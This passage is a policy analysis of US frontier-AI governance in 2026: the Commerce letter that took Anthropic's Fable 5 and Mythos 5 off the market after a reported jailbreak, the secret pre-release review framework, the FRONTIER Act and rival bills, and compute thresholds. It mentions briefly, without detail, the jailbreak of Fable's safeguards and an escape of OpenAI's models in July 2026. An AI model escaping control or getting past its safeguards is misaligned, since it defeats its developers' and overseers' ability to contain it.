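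On 12 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic a letter requiring it to get a licence before giving either model to any foreign person anywhere, including foreigners living in the United States and its own foreign employees. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to the Bloomberg report in News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026).

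American citizens and permanent residents could legally have kept using both models. But Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. The same letter would have harmed a developer that verified its users' nationality much less, because it could have kept its American customers.

Anthropic had little formal protection:

- **Notice.** The requirement took effect immediately. David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI adviser, says that officials had first asked Anthropic to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, and that it refused. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, sets this account beside the company's.
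- **Reasons.** The letter contained no specific explanation. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026), the company wrote that officials had given it only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak.
- **Appeal.** Lutnick explained how to apply for a licence, but not what Anthropic had to show to get one. The 2018 export control act exempts most decisions under it from the ordinary rules for challenging agencies in court. A company would mainly have to argue that Commerce had exceeded its powers or violated the Constitution.

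On 18 June, two Democratic and two Republican members of the House asked Lutnick about most of these gaps. In their letter, published by Rep. Liccardo's office (2026), they also asked whether other models had the same capability and whether Commerce had judged them all by the same standard.

Anthropic negotiated instead of suing. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) reports that on 26 June Lutnick allowed it to supply Mythos 5 to more than 100 listed American institutions. Commerce lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also flagged harmless coding requests more often. It had also promised the government early access to future models that advance capabilities relevant to national security, prompt warnings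 about serious jailbreaks, and staff and computing power for joint research. Anthropic says that some of this continued existing work. Still, it publicly committed to early access, which the June order had left optional, during a dispute over whether it could sell its best models.

It is hard to tell from public evidence whether the withdrawal was justified. Sacks said the jailbreak enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon". Anthropic reported that every model it tested, including much weaker ones, could produce the same exploit demonstration. It also said that CAISI's researchers found both the old and the new safeguards extraordinarily strong. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the export control agency BIS, told Congress that the letter was based on the government's own evaluation of the risks, and named CAISI as the part of Commerce that does such assessments (S&P Global, 2026). Both accounts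 could be true, since strong safeguards can have one serious flaw. But Anthropic has an obvious interest in its version, and the government has not published its own evidence.

### Did export law allow this?

Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, which Commerce sends privately to tell a company that it now needs a licence for a specific kind of export. Commerce has fairly regularly used such letters to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular customers in China. Just Security calls the tool familiar but the breadth of this use unprecedented.

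The letter cited a regulation on exports for military-intelligence use by certain countries, including Russia and China, and a section of the 2018 act that allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds that the regulation fits the letter poorly. The regulation concerns spies and soldiers from a defined set of countries, but the letter also covered a Canadian accountant, and Lutnick did not explain which military-intelligence uses he had in mind.

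Using a chatbot may not be an export at all. Under the regulations, a company makes a "deemed export" only when it "releases" controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States. Someone who uses Fable sends a prompt and gets an answer without seeing the model's weights or source code. BIS has treated cloud computing as a service outside the export rules, and has said that potential access to technology is not by itself a release.

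Commerce could argue that foreign companies can distil a model from its replies, so access amounts to release. The essay responds that the rules do not treat ordinary compiled software as a deemed export, even though a skilled engineer can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it. Rozenshtein also suggests that a particular answer could itself be controlled technology if it contained information needed to build, for example, a controlled hacking tool. That theory might support limits on certain answers, but the letter restricted the models as a whole.

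Rozenshtein calls the legal framework "facially plausible" but notes that in January the House passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, apparently because it thought new legislation was necessary. Commerce would have had a stronger legal basis if it had controlled only the weights, which would have affected Anthropic's foreign staff but almost none of its customers. The part of the letter that took the models off the market therefore had the weakest legal basis.

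The company Legion Legaltech sued on 23 June, arguing among other things that access to a model is not a release. Commerce lifted the controls a week later, which removed the most urgent reason for a court to rule.

### The limited release of GPT-5.6

The Office of the National Cyber Director and the White House science office asked OpenAI, but did not order it, to give its next model, GPT-5.6, only to a small group of government-approved partners at first. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) describes this as the first time the government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch. OpenAI released the model to around 20 companies on 26 June, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026).

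*Previewing GPT-5.6 Sol* (OpenAI, 2026) called this a short-term step and said such a process should not become "the long-term default". The administration approved a broad launch on 8 July. As far as is publicly known, OpenAI could legally have refused the request, but refusing would have been seriously risky because Commerce had taken its main competitor's best models off the market two weeks earlier.

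### What is known about the framework

The White House said on 3 August that it had finished the framework by the deadline, and it briefed companies on the contents the next day. It does not plan to publish the text. Most of what outsiders know comes from people who attended the briefings or heard about them.

The framework reportedly covers closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities that pose national security risks. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) adds that the framework does not clearly define "state of the art". *White House AI Guidelines Exempt U.S. Open Models From Government Review* (Ramkumar, 2026) reports that the test is performance on hacking and cybersecurity benchmarks. By that account, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google would probably have to take part, while Meta and SpaceX might not. The exemption for open models is a large gap, because nobody can recall an open model after its release.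 Smaller and open-source labs, which benefit from the exemption, told Fortune (2026) they worried that customers would come to prefer closed models with apparent government approval.

The non-profit Protect Democracy requested the text in August under the Freedom of Information Act and then sued (Allen, 2026, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*). The two sides reached an agreement in September, but the government still declined to produce the key documents (The Information, *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*). On 30 October it listed 30 relevant records, totalling 60 pages, and withheld every page.

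Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) describes the list. The framework is a seven-page document dated 31 July. The government claims it is exempt from disclosure because it is classified, protected by another statute, and internal or privileged. The last claim looks weak for a finished document that officials have discussed with companies, so the dispute will probably depend on the other two. Protect Democracy also asked for the documents identifying the trusted partners and the framework's legal authority, and received neither. Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026) adds that it is unclear whether a company in the scheme may still share its model with foreign governments. The answer matters to Britain's AI Security Institute, which tested Fable's safeguards before release.

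### Is this licensing in practice?

Conner, who works at the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, argues in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* that no single step amounts to licensing, but that together the steps let the president decide what standards a model must meet, who gets it early and when the public can have it. He worries that officials could secretly give one political party early access to a model and refuse it to the other, though he offers no evidence that they have done this. *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the Foundation for American Innovation, a right-leaning think tank, also calls the system a de facto licensing regime.

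In July a White House official denied to CNBC that the administration approves private companies' releases (*The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models*, 2026). The America First Policy Institute, which is sympathetic to the administration, says the order only formalises what developers were already doing. This is partly true, since Anthropic and OpenAI had both chosen to give their strongest cybersecurity models to selected defenders first. But the companies used to pick those defenders themselves, and CNBC's sources say the government now dictates who gets access.

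The best evidence for Conner's view is Kessler's reply in July to a congressman who asked how the government could get the next developer to come forward. Kessler said developers who skip the order's pathway should by now realise that BIS has "tools at our disposal" for restricting their models. Industry executives likewise told Ramkumar that bypassing the review would be risky.

"Licensing" was literally accurate for Anthropic for eighteen days in June. "Licensing in practice" still seems a fair description of the pressure on the few companies with closed frontier models, but it overstates the pressure on the industry as a whole, because the framework leaves out open models and weaker closed ones. Commerce is not publicly known to have sent a second letter like the one it sent Anthropic, though such letters are private. If it never does, the threat will gradually weaken.

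A real licence would also give developers some assurance that they can keep selling a model. The current arrangement gives none, even to a company that cooperates fully. Anthropic worked with the government for weeks before the launch to test Fable's safeguards, but Commerce still acted against the model three days after its release.

### Neither a standard nor a statute

Suppose the Consumer Product Safety Commission invited toymakers to show it new toys before sale, under terms it kept secret. Suppose also that the customs service could block a toymaker's exports under a smuggling law, and that officials hinted it might do so to companies that declined the invitation. Most large toymakers would accept, although no law required them to.

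| | Voluntary standard | Statute | The 2026 arrangement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who sets the terms | A standards body, by consensus | A legislature | Officials, after talks with a few companies |
| Who can read them | Anyone, often for a fee | Anyone | Officials and participating companies |
| Risk of ignoring them | Lost business | The penalties in the statute | Perhaps an export restriction, perhaps nothing |
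| Reward for following them | A better reputation, or a legal benefit if a law grants one | The company is within the law | The government's goodwill |

The main advantage of this arrangement is speed. If the jailbreak had been as dangerous as Sacks claimed, three days would have been a good response time, and neither a standards committee nor Congress could have acted as quickly. Anthropic accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wants a statute to define the process.

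The main drawback is that the penalty has little to do with the conduct the government wants. Export law controls foreigners' access to American technology and has no rule on how well a developer must test a model. Commerce can therefore restrict a carefully tested model, and would struggle to restrict a dangerous one that only Americans could use. This mismatch also makes it hard for courts to help. A developer that thought the framework's terms unreasonable would have no order to challenge, because the terms bind nobody. If it ignored them and then received a letter like Anthropic's, it could go to court, but the case would be about the meaning of "export".

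## What would the bills in Congress require, and which agency would be in charge?

By early December 2026 Congress had passed no law on frontier AI, but members had proposed many. The main one is the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925. Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced it in July with five original cosponsors, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). One of them was Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat who had worked with him on an earlier draft. The bill would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, require outside checks on the largest developers, and let the Secretary of Commerce suspend a dangerous model. It would also override most requirements of the frontier AI laws in California, New York and Illinois.

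### Three tiers of developer

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) defines a frontier model much as California's SB 53 does, with the same threshold of 10^26 operations. Any company that has started to train one is a frontier developer. Two higher tiers are based on the revenue and AI spending of a company and its affiliates over the previous 36 months, and each tier adds to the duties of the one below.

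| Tier | Financial test | Duties added |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | None | Publish a report with each new or substantially modified model; report critical safety incidents |
| Large | Over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending | Publish and follow a safety framework; have a yearly outside audit; register and pay a fee; report regularly on risks from internal use |
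| Very large | Over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending | Retain a licensed verifier to judge whether the company's precautions are adequate |

A company has to meet both the spending and the revenue threshold. One that spent $12 billion on AI but took in only $3 billion would count as large, not very large. The spending test mostly closes the gap that SB 53 leaves for well-funded start-ups with little revenue. Under the FRONTIER Act, such a start-up would count as large once it had spent $1 billion and taken in a little over $50 million. A laboratory with no product to sell would still not be covered, however much it spent.

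As in California, a large developer would set its own risk thresholds in its framework. But the regulator, a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, would have 180 days to issue minimum requirements for frameworks and would have to review them every year. The government could therefore object that a framework is too vague, which California cannot easily do.

The duty to report incidents would also be broader than California's. Unauthorised access to a model's weights and loss of control of a model would both count, even if nobody was hurt. A developer would have 72 hours to report once it had good reason to believe an incident had occurred. Under this duty, OpenAI would probably have had to report its models' escape in July 2026.

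Each violation would carry a penalty of up to $1 million, and every day would count as a separate violation, so a company that reported an incident 20 days late could owe $20 million. Unlike California's civil penalties, these penalties would apply to frontier developers of every size.

The Under Secretary could raise the thresholds for compute, revenue and spending but could not lower them. The bill requires the official to set each one at the level that best captures the developers who pose a catastrophic risk, taking better algorithms into account. But better algorithms are mostly a reason to lower the compute threshold. If someone found a way to build an equally dangerous model with 5 × 10^25 operations, the Under Secretary would have to ask Congress for a new law, whereas the European Commission can move its threshold in either direction. The official would have to review the thresholds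 at least every two years and publish the result, but would consider only whether to raise them. This restriction reassures small companies that the agency will not expand its own reach. A limit on how far the agency could lower the thresholds would also have reassured them, while leaving it some room to respond to better algorithms.

### Auditors and licensed verifiers

The bill provides for two kinds of outside check. An auditor would check whether a large developer had followed its own framework. A very large developer would also need an independent verification organisation, or verifier, to assess whether its framework and safeguards were good enough. A company could therefore pass the audit but fail the verification if it followed a weak framework.

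Under the legal definition, a model is "good enough" if its expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the probability and size of each. If a verifier estimated that a model had a 1 in 10,000 chance per year of causing a $1 trillion disaster, the expected loss would be $100 million a year. A popular model that brought its users billions of dollars in benefits would pass easily, although many people would not accept that risk. The verifier would also have to defend the 1 in 10,000 figure, which nobody can reliably estimate.

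A verifier would report at least every six months, to the company and the Under Secretary at the same time. The company would have 14 days to explain what it was doing about any recommendations. The verifier would then have another seven days to say whether that was adequate. If the verifier found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours.

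The bill requires the company to respond to the recommendations but not to carry them out. The Under Secretary would specify in regulations when corrective action is mandatory, so much of the verifiers' influence would depend on rules that nobody has written yet.

The developer would choose its own verifier and presumably pay it, which creates the same temptation towards leniency as in Illinois. Licensing is meant to counter this. A verifier would have to show that it was independent of the AI industry, and it would lose its licence if models it had approved proved inadequately protected, unless the company had ignored its warning. But a licence would also bring near-total immunity from lawsuits over a catastrophe. Victims could sue only for death or serious injury, and only by proving wilful misconduct with clear and convincing evidence. Few firms might take the work without this immunity,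 since one claim could bankrupt them, but it would leave the fear of losing the licence as about the only legal pressure on a verifier to be careful.

The verification duty would begin a year after the Under Secretary licensed the first verifier able to take on a client. If Congress passed the bill on 1 July 2027, the licensing rules would be due on 28 December 2027. If the first licence followed on 1 July 2028, very large developers would have until 1 July 2029 to retain a verifier. If no organisation qualified, the duty would never begin. The EU similarly postponed its high-risk duties, partly because the standards were late.

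Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group, argues that the government should do this work itself until a private market exists, and should always be able to act when private assurers fail. That seems right for the first few years, but it would require many more testers than CAISI, NIST's small model-testing unit, can afford on its current budget.

### How the government could stop a model

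Under the bill, developers could release a model without prior approval. Large developers would have to register, but registration mostly means filing ownership and contact information, and the bill gives the government no power to refuse it. The Secretary of Commerce could suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of a model that presented an imminent catastrophic risk.

The Secretary would start with a provisional order, based on a preliminary judgement. Suppose a developer received one on 1 March 2028.

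| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 11 March | Last day for the developer to request a hearing |
| 10 April | Last day for the Secretary to decide, if the developer made its request on 11 March |
| 15 April | The provisional order expires, 45 days after it began |
| 9 July | A final order issued on 10 April expires, 90 days after it began |

The Secretary could renew a final order for up to 90 days at a time, with a new finding for each renewal. Violating an order would cost up to $10 million a day, and a wilful violation could bring ten years in prison. By default, an order would also cover later models trained in substantial part on the suspended model's outputs, so a developer could not use distillation to get around it.

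Courts would have little say in the first weeks. The developer could bring a constitutional claim at any time, but other claims would have to wait for a final order. The federal district court in Washington would hear those claims and could overturn the order only if it was arbitrary or otherwise unlawful. In June 2026, Commerce's export controls on Anthropic's models lasted eighteen days. A provisional order that short would end before a court could consider whether the evidence supported it.

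This bill would still have given Anthropic more protection than it had in June. The Secretary would have had to state the basis for the order and the conditions for lifting it, tell Congress within three days, and normally give the company a chance to fix the problem first. At a hearing, the Secretary would have had to share the evidence and bear the burden of proof.

The bill also makes this procedure the only way for a federal official, including the president, to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. That would discourage another letter like the one Anthropic received, but might not prevent it. Commerce could say it was worried about foreign access to American technology, and a court would then have to decide what its real reason was.

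Anthropic has proposed a different procedure in a confidential bill it had been circulating in Congress, which Politico published in October 2026. The government could block a model only after showing a court that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. According to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's proposed AI safety bill*, the proposal applies when 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage are at stake, and would in effect make Commerce the only agency able to stop a model. Those figures are close to the ones in SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act, but The Next Web reported that evaluators would need no licence under Anthropic's bill and that safety advocates called it weaker than the FRONTIER Act.

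Anthropic has an obvious interest in making such orders harder to obtain. But getting a judge's approval can be quick, because federal judges can issue temporary restraining orders within hours. A reasonable compromise would let the Secretary act first and require a judge to review the evidence within about a week.

### From standards body to licensor

Between June and November 2026, the sponsors changed their minds about who should run this system.

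| Version | Official in charge | Who fills the post |
|---|---|---|
| Great American AI Act, June draft | Director of CAISI | Secretary of Commerce |
| FRONTIER Act, July | Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security | Secretary of Commerce |
| Trahan's revision, November | Head of an Office of AI Security | The president, with Senate confirmation |

The June document, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), was a discussion draft of nearly 300 pages. It would have given CAISI a permanent legal basis and a wide range of tasks. A summary from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan lists voluntary guidelines and standards on AI security among them, and developers would also have sent CAISI their incident reports. The legal think tank LawAI explains that CAISI would also have set up and run the system of outside verifiers. The same unit would have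 tested models by agreement and decided which verifiers could inspect the largest developers.

The main argument for combining these jobs is expertise. CAISI's staff already test leading models, so they should be good at judging whether a verifier is competent. They could also update the licensing criteria as testing methods improve. NIST already accredits testing laboratories through a voluntary programme, so it has experience assessing evaluators.

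CAISI would risk losing the candour that comes with voluntary testing. If the same staff received mandatory incident reports that could lead to fines, a company's lawyers would want to control what those staff saw. A verifier that wanted a licence would probably treat every "should" in CAISI's voluntary guidelines as a "shall", even though no consensus committee had agreed to make it a requirement. Companies would also have more reason to lobby over technical questions, such as how to score a test, if the answer affected who passed.

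A regulator that can legally demand documents depends less on developers' goodwill. Giving up some goodwill for that power may be worth it with the largest developers, but it would be a pity to lose the voluntary channel as well. The July bill preserves that channel by leaving CAISI out and giving the legal powers to the new Under Secretary. A separate bill from the House Science Committee (2026) would put CAISI into law as the Center for AI Security and Innovation. If Congress passed both, the standards body and the licensor would be in the same department but under different officials.

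A new office would be at a disadvantage because it starts with nothing. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, a post on the forum LessWrong, points out that the bill gives the Under Secretary a long list of duties but creates the position only through one line in its definitions. Three sets of regulations would be due within 180 days. The bill lets the Under Secretary charge fees to cover the cost of registration, but it sets aside no money for licensing verifiers or reading their reports.

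The appointment could also be challenged in court. Under the Constitution, a department head may appoint only "inferior" officers, and the Senate must confirm more senior ones. A developer facing a fine could argue that the Under Secretary, who would write binding rules for the industry and license its inspectors, is too senior for the Secretary to appoint alone. The government would have a good answer, since the Secretary could supervise and dismiss the Under Secretary, but the dispute could take years.

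Trahan's revision would remove that argument by requiring Senate confirmation. She released a summary on 19 November, with the full text to follow, according to Targeted News Service. Confirmation would also give the official more standing and let senators question a nominee in public, but it can take months, and the president could still dismiss the official.

### Energy, Homeland Security or the Federal Trade Commission?

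Other proposals would put a different department in charge. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, from Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, would have the Energy Department test models trained with more than 10^26 operations. A developer could not release such a model without taking part in the testing programme, so the bill is stricter about release than the FRONTIER Act.

Senator Marsha Blackburn's proposal would require large frontier developers to report to the Department of Homeland Security on catastrophic risks. The AI Kill Switch Act, which Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced in July after the OpenAI escape, would require developers to be able to slow down, suspend or shut down their most advanced systems. Under that bill, Homeland Security could also order developers to take emergency action after consulting the Secretary of Commerce and the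 director of national intelligence, according to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident* (2026).

The AI Foundation Model Transparency Act would have the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which protects consumers, set disclosure rules for developers. A Senate measure in September would also have the FTC enforce disclosure requirements for certain AI companies (Gold, 2026, *Senators move to force AI companies to disclose more*).

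| Agency | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Commerce | Has CAISI's model testers and runs export controls | Also exists to promote American business |
| Energy | Has national laboratories with supercomputers and nuclear weapons experts | Has little experience of supervising software companies |
| Homeland Security | Works with the operators of power grids, pipelines and other critical infrastructure | Has done much less testing of frontier models than CAISI |
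| FTC | Is used to investigating companies for deceptive claims | Has no expertise in biological or nuclear weapons |

Commerce would both promote and regulate AI companies, as the Atomic Energy Commission did with nuclear power until 1974, when Congress split the commission up, partly because critics thought it was too close to the industry. A Secretary of Commerce whose job includes helping American AI companies sell abroad might likewise hesitate to suspend the most successful model on the market. Still, Commerce seems the best choice for assessing models, because it already has the people and the working relationships. Energy's laboratories could do the classified tests for it. The FTC is better suited to disclosure rules, where the main question is whether a company is telling the truth.

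If Congress split the work by passing both the FRONTIER Act and the AI Kill Switch Act, two departments could try to stop the same model under different procedures. The FRONTIER Act's exclusivity clause would also conflict with the other bill. Congress would have to choose one department, at least for emergencies.

### A federal ceiling or a federal floor?

Preemption, the displacement of state law by federal law, has caused more argument than the choice of agency. The June draft would have blocked, for three years, state laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models (Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026)). It would have covered the frontier laws and, according to a document from Trahan's office cited by Roll Call, California's law requiring summaries of training data.

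The July bill is narrower. It would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on developers in three areas: disclosure about catastrophic risks, outside auditing and incident reporting. States could not add stricter duties in those areas even if the federal ones proved too weak. They could still regulate how people use AI, protect children, and set rules for their own purchases. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* names SB 53, the RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 as the kind of laws the clause is meant to displace. The bill also has no three-year limit.

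The preemption clause has two drafting problems. First, California could argue that SB 53 is not "new" because it was already in force, and a court would have to weigh the bill's wording against the sponsors' stated aim. Second, the clause would apply on enactment, while large developers would have a year to publish their federal frameworks. During that year, they might have no enforceable duty to follow a framework. Starting preemption only when the matching federal duty begins would solve this.

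Supporters of a ceiling want one set of rules. Representative Scott Peters, quoted by the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, praised the bill for its uniform standards "instead of a fifty-state patchwork". OpenAI proposed a similar approach in June, calling it "reverse federalism". As the Institute for Security and Technology (2026) describes it, Congress would first copy the three state laws into federal law and then preempt the states. Some sceptics also came to support the July bill because its clause was narrower. In a statement published by Capitol Releases, Nat Purser of AVERI, which works on AI auditing, called the bill the strongest AI safety proposal to date. The consumer group Public Knowledge also endorsed it.

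Many critics object more to losing state rules than to federal ones. In September a coalition of groups, including Consumer Reports and Common Sense Media, told Senate leaders that Congress "should not eliminate strong state laws in exchange for weaker federal standards" (ARI (2026)). The coalition also wanted the government, not companies, to set the safety standards. Some conservatives oppose preemption too. Representative Chip Roy of Texas called it a "non-starter", according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. The LessWrong post *Congress moves at tech pace* warns that courts might strike down parts of the federal law after it had displaced the state laws.

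The July bill dropped the June draft's full set of whistleblower protections. ARI's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* objects that whistleblowers would have no avenue for reporting violations. The bill would let any member of the public report a safety incident in confidence, but it would not stop a company from firing an employee who did so. California's protections for safety staff would probably survive, since they fall outside the three preempted areas, but they would not help people working in most other states.

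As written, the July bill is stronger than SB 53 in several ways, including its wider definition of an incident, daily penalties and verifiers. If a federal regulator enforced it well, the public would lose little from a federal ceiling on state rules. But an administration might not enforce it, just as Commerce declined to enforce its own AI Diffusion Rule for eighteen months. The bill partly guards against this by letting a state attorney general who had opted in sue under the federal law. However, if the US Attorney General sued over the same violation, the state's case would have to wait, and a small federal settlement might end it.

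In November the proposals shifted towards a federal minimum that states could exceed. On the day Trahan released her summary, Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer published an outline of another bill, the SAFE AI Act. It would require safety frameworks, incident reports and more transparency, and would create civil penalties and a targeted emergency power to stop dangerous models. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026) quotes Jacobs calling it "a floor – not a ceiling". Maloy, a Utah Republican, wanted to leave room for her state's safeguards.

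A federal floor protects the public better if federal enforcement is weak, but it gives companies less in return for accepting federal duties. ARI has suggested a middle course of narrow, conditional preemption. Congress could, for example, let state duties resume if the federal regulator missed its deadlines or stopped publishing its yearly report. Developers would then have a single set of rules for as long as the regulator met those conditions.

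### Prospects in the next Congress

Bills expire at the end of the Congress in which they are introduced, so H.R. 9925 will lapse on 3 January 2027 unless it passes first, which looks very unlikely. Representative Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat, had pushed for a committee session on it in September and wanted to add language on containing models during testing (Kelley (2026), in *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*).

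Meanwhile, senators were negotiating a bill of their own. They debated letting the Secretary of Commerce demand proof that developers were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm (Reuters, *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks*, 2026). This "duty of care" would go further than a duty to publish a framework, because a company could follow its framework and still be careless. The draft would also have let the government block unsafe models and would have overridden state AI laws (Stan, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, 2026). The talks were the most likely route to a law in 2026, but negotiators disagreed about how far to go (Gold, *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks*, 2026).

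Democrats won both chambers in November, so from January they will decide which bills get a vote. This probably helps Trahan's revision and the SAFE AI Act, although Beyer was still seeking comments on the latter before writing the full text. It also helps Senator Maria Cantwell, a senior Democrat on the Senate commerce committee, whose plan calls for mandatory safety standards and continuous independent testing (Stiffler, 2026, *Sen. Maria Cantwell outlines six-point plan to regulate frontier AI*). But most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, and President Trump can veto whatever passes, so the sponsors will need many Republican votes.

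The two parties already agree on a lot. Both the FRONTIER Act and the SAFE AI Act outline have sponsors from each party, and both include safety frameworks, incident reports, some kind of outside check and an emergency power. Preemption is the issue most likely to prevent a deal. The administration and much of the industry want a federal ceiling, which state rules could not exceed, and may see little reason to accept new federal duties without one. Supporters of a federal floor, which states could build on, can wait because all three state frontier laws will have begun to apply by the time the new Congress meets.

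## How well do compute thresholds pick out the models that matter?

Compute thresholds pick out the leading AI developers fairly well, but they are much worse at separating dangerous models from harmless ones. Better methods keep reducing the compute needed for a given ability. Training compute also doesn't reflect how much a model reasons when it is used or how many people use it. The thresholds now in force also miss specialised biological models.

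### How many models are above the thresholds?

The most recent full count of models at or above 10^25 FLOP is Epoch AI's, which runs to mid-2025 and lists 33 models from 12 developers. OpenAI has eight, Google six and Anthropic five. The rest belong to Meta, xAI, Nvidia, Mistral AI, Inflection AI, Saudi Aramco and the Chinese companies ByteDance, Huawei and Zhipu AI. Epoch could not rule out that another 22 models belonged on the list.

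Only two of the 33 have estimates above the usual American threshold of 10^26. They are xAI's Grok-3, at 4.6 × 10^26, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, at 1.5 × 10^26. Epoch AI separately puts the later Grok 4 at about 5 × 10^26 and describes its training run as the largest known.

Few of these figures come from the developers. Epoch took a total directly from the company only for Inflection-2, though Meta has also published one for its largest Llama 3 model. Epoch rates nine of the 33 entries as high-precision, 14 as low-precision and ten as speculative. Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* describes a similar three-level scale, on which estimates may be wrong by a factor of 3, 10 or 30. For Claude Opus 4, one of the speculative entries, Epoch thought the total was probably between 5 × 10^25 and 2 × 10^26, so the model may not have passed the American threshold.

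When a developer discloses too little for a direct calculation, Epoch often infers the compute from benchmark scores. It tested this method on models whose compute it knew, and the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. The method put Alibaba's Qwen-2.5 72B at 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP, above the EU threshold, but the true figure was 7.9 × 10^24, below it.

Two forecasts from 2025 estimate how many models regulators should expect to cross the thresholds. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* extrapolates investment, hardware prices and the number of models released each year. The Centre for the Governance of AI published the other forecast, *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*.

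| Forecast | Threshold | Date | Models above it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | 10^26 | Start of 2026 | 10 |
| Epoch AI | 10^26 | Start of 2027 | About 30 (10 to 80 in other scenarios) |
| Epoch AI | 10^26 | 2030 | 235 (61 to 528) |
| *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* | 10^25 | End of 2028 | 103 to 306 |

In early December 2026, only the three models named above had published Epoch estimates above 10^26 FLOP, far fewer than 30. That is weak evidence against the forecast, because developers rarely publish enough information for an estimate. Grok 4 came out in July 2025, and someone has very likely trained a larger model since. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* puts the largest known data centre at the equivalent of 1.5 million H100 chips. If it ran at 40% of its peak speed on a single model, it would pass 10^25 FLOP in under five hours and 10^26 in about two days.

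The forecasts also depend on what counts as a model. Epoch counts each large training run once, so DeepSeek's V3 and the R1 model built on it are one entry. A regulator that wanted a separate file for each released version would have many more entries. Epoch concludes that regulators will have to either handle many models or raise their thresholds. The number of developers is a better guide to the workload if a company can describe its security and testing once for all its models. Even a small office could manage a dozen developers.

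### Does more compute mean a more capable model?

GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 because OpenAI put more effort into the later stages of training on a smaller model, according to Epoch AI's *AI software progress*. Yet GPT-5 scores higher in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which combines results from 38 benchmarks into one capability score per model. GPT-4.5 scores 2.09 and GPT-5, at its high reasoning setting, scores 2.65. By the paper's formula relating scores to the length of task a model can handle, these scores correspond to tasks that take a person about 23 minutes and about three hours.

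Grok 4 scores 2.51, below GPT-5, despite its record training run. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports that some observers suspect xAI lacked the algorithmic improvements other developers had made.

These cases show that compute is a poor way to rank the leading models. A threshold only has to separate them from the thousands of models that used a hundredth or a thousandth as much compute, which is easier. Across that wider range, the paper finds that capability rises by roughly the same amount each time compute is multiplied by a given factor. But many compute figures for closed models are inferred from benchmark results, so they aren't independent evidence that compute predicts those results.

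### Why a fixed threshold goes out of date

Researchers measure algorithmic progress as the yearly fall in the training compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance. This measure includes gains from better training data as well as better algorithms.

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* models it like this:

C = k × log(F) + b

C is the capability score and F is the training compute. k measures how much extra compute helps, and b measures the quality of the developer's methods. The paper estimates k at 0.168 from three generations of Meta's Llama models, with each generation trained at several sizes using the same recipe. Among leading models, b rose by 0.297 a year. The compute needed to reach a given C therefore fell each year by a factor of e^(0.297 ÷ 0.168), or about 6.

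That result is sensitive to k. The Llama 2 models alone give a factor of 4, while Llama 3.1 alone gives 20. The full range is 1 to 50.

Other methods give different answers. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) cites a 2024 study of 231 language models released between 2012 and 2023, which found that developers could match earlier results with half the compute after about 8.4 months. The study's 95% confidence range for that halving time ran from 4.5 months to 14.3. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Anson Ho, who worked on that study, now guesses that the compute needed falls by a factor of around 10 a year, with an 80% chance that the factor lies between 2 and 50. The highest estimate here is from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which works on the risks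 of advanced AI. For each of several capability levels, MIRI measured how quickly the smallest amount of compute used to reach that level fell.

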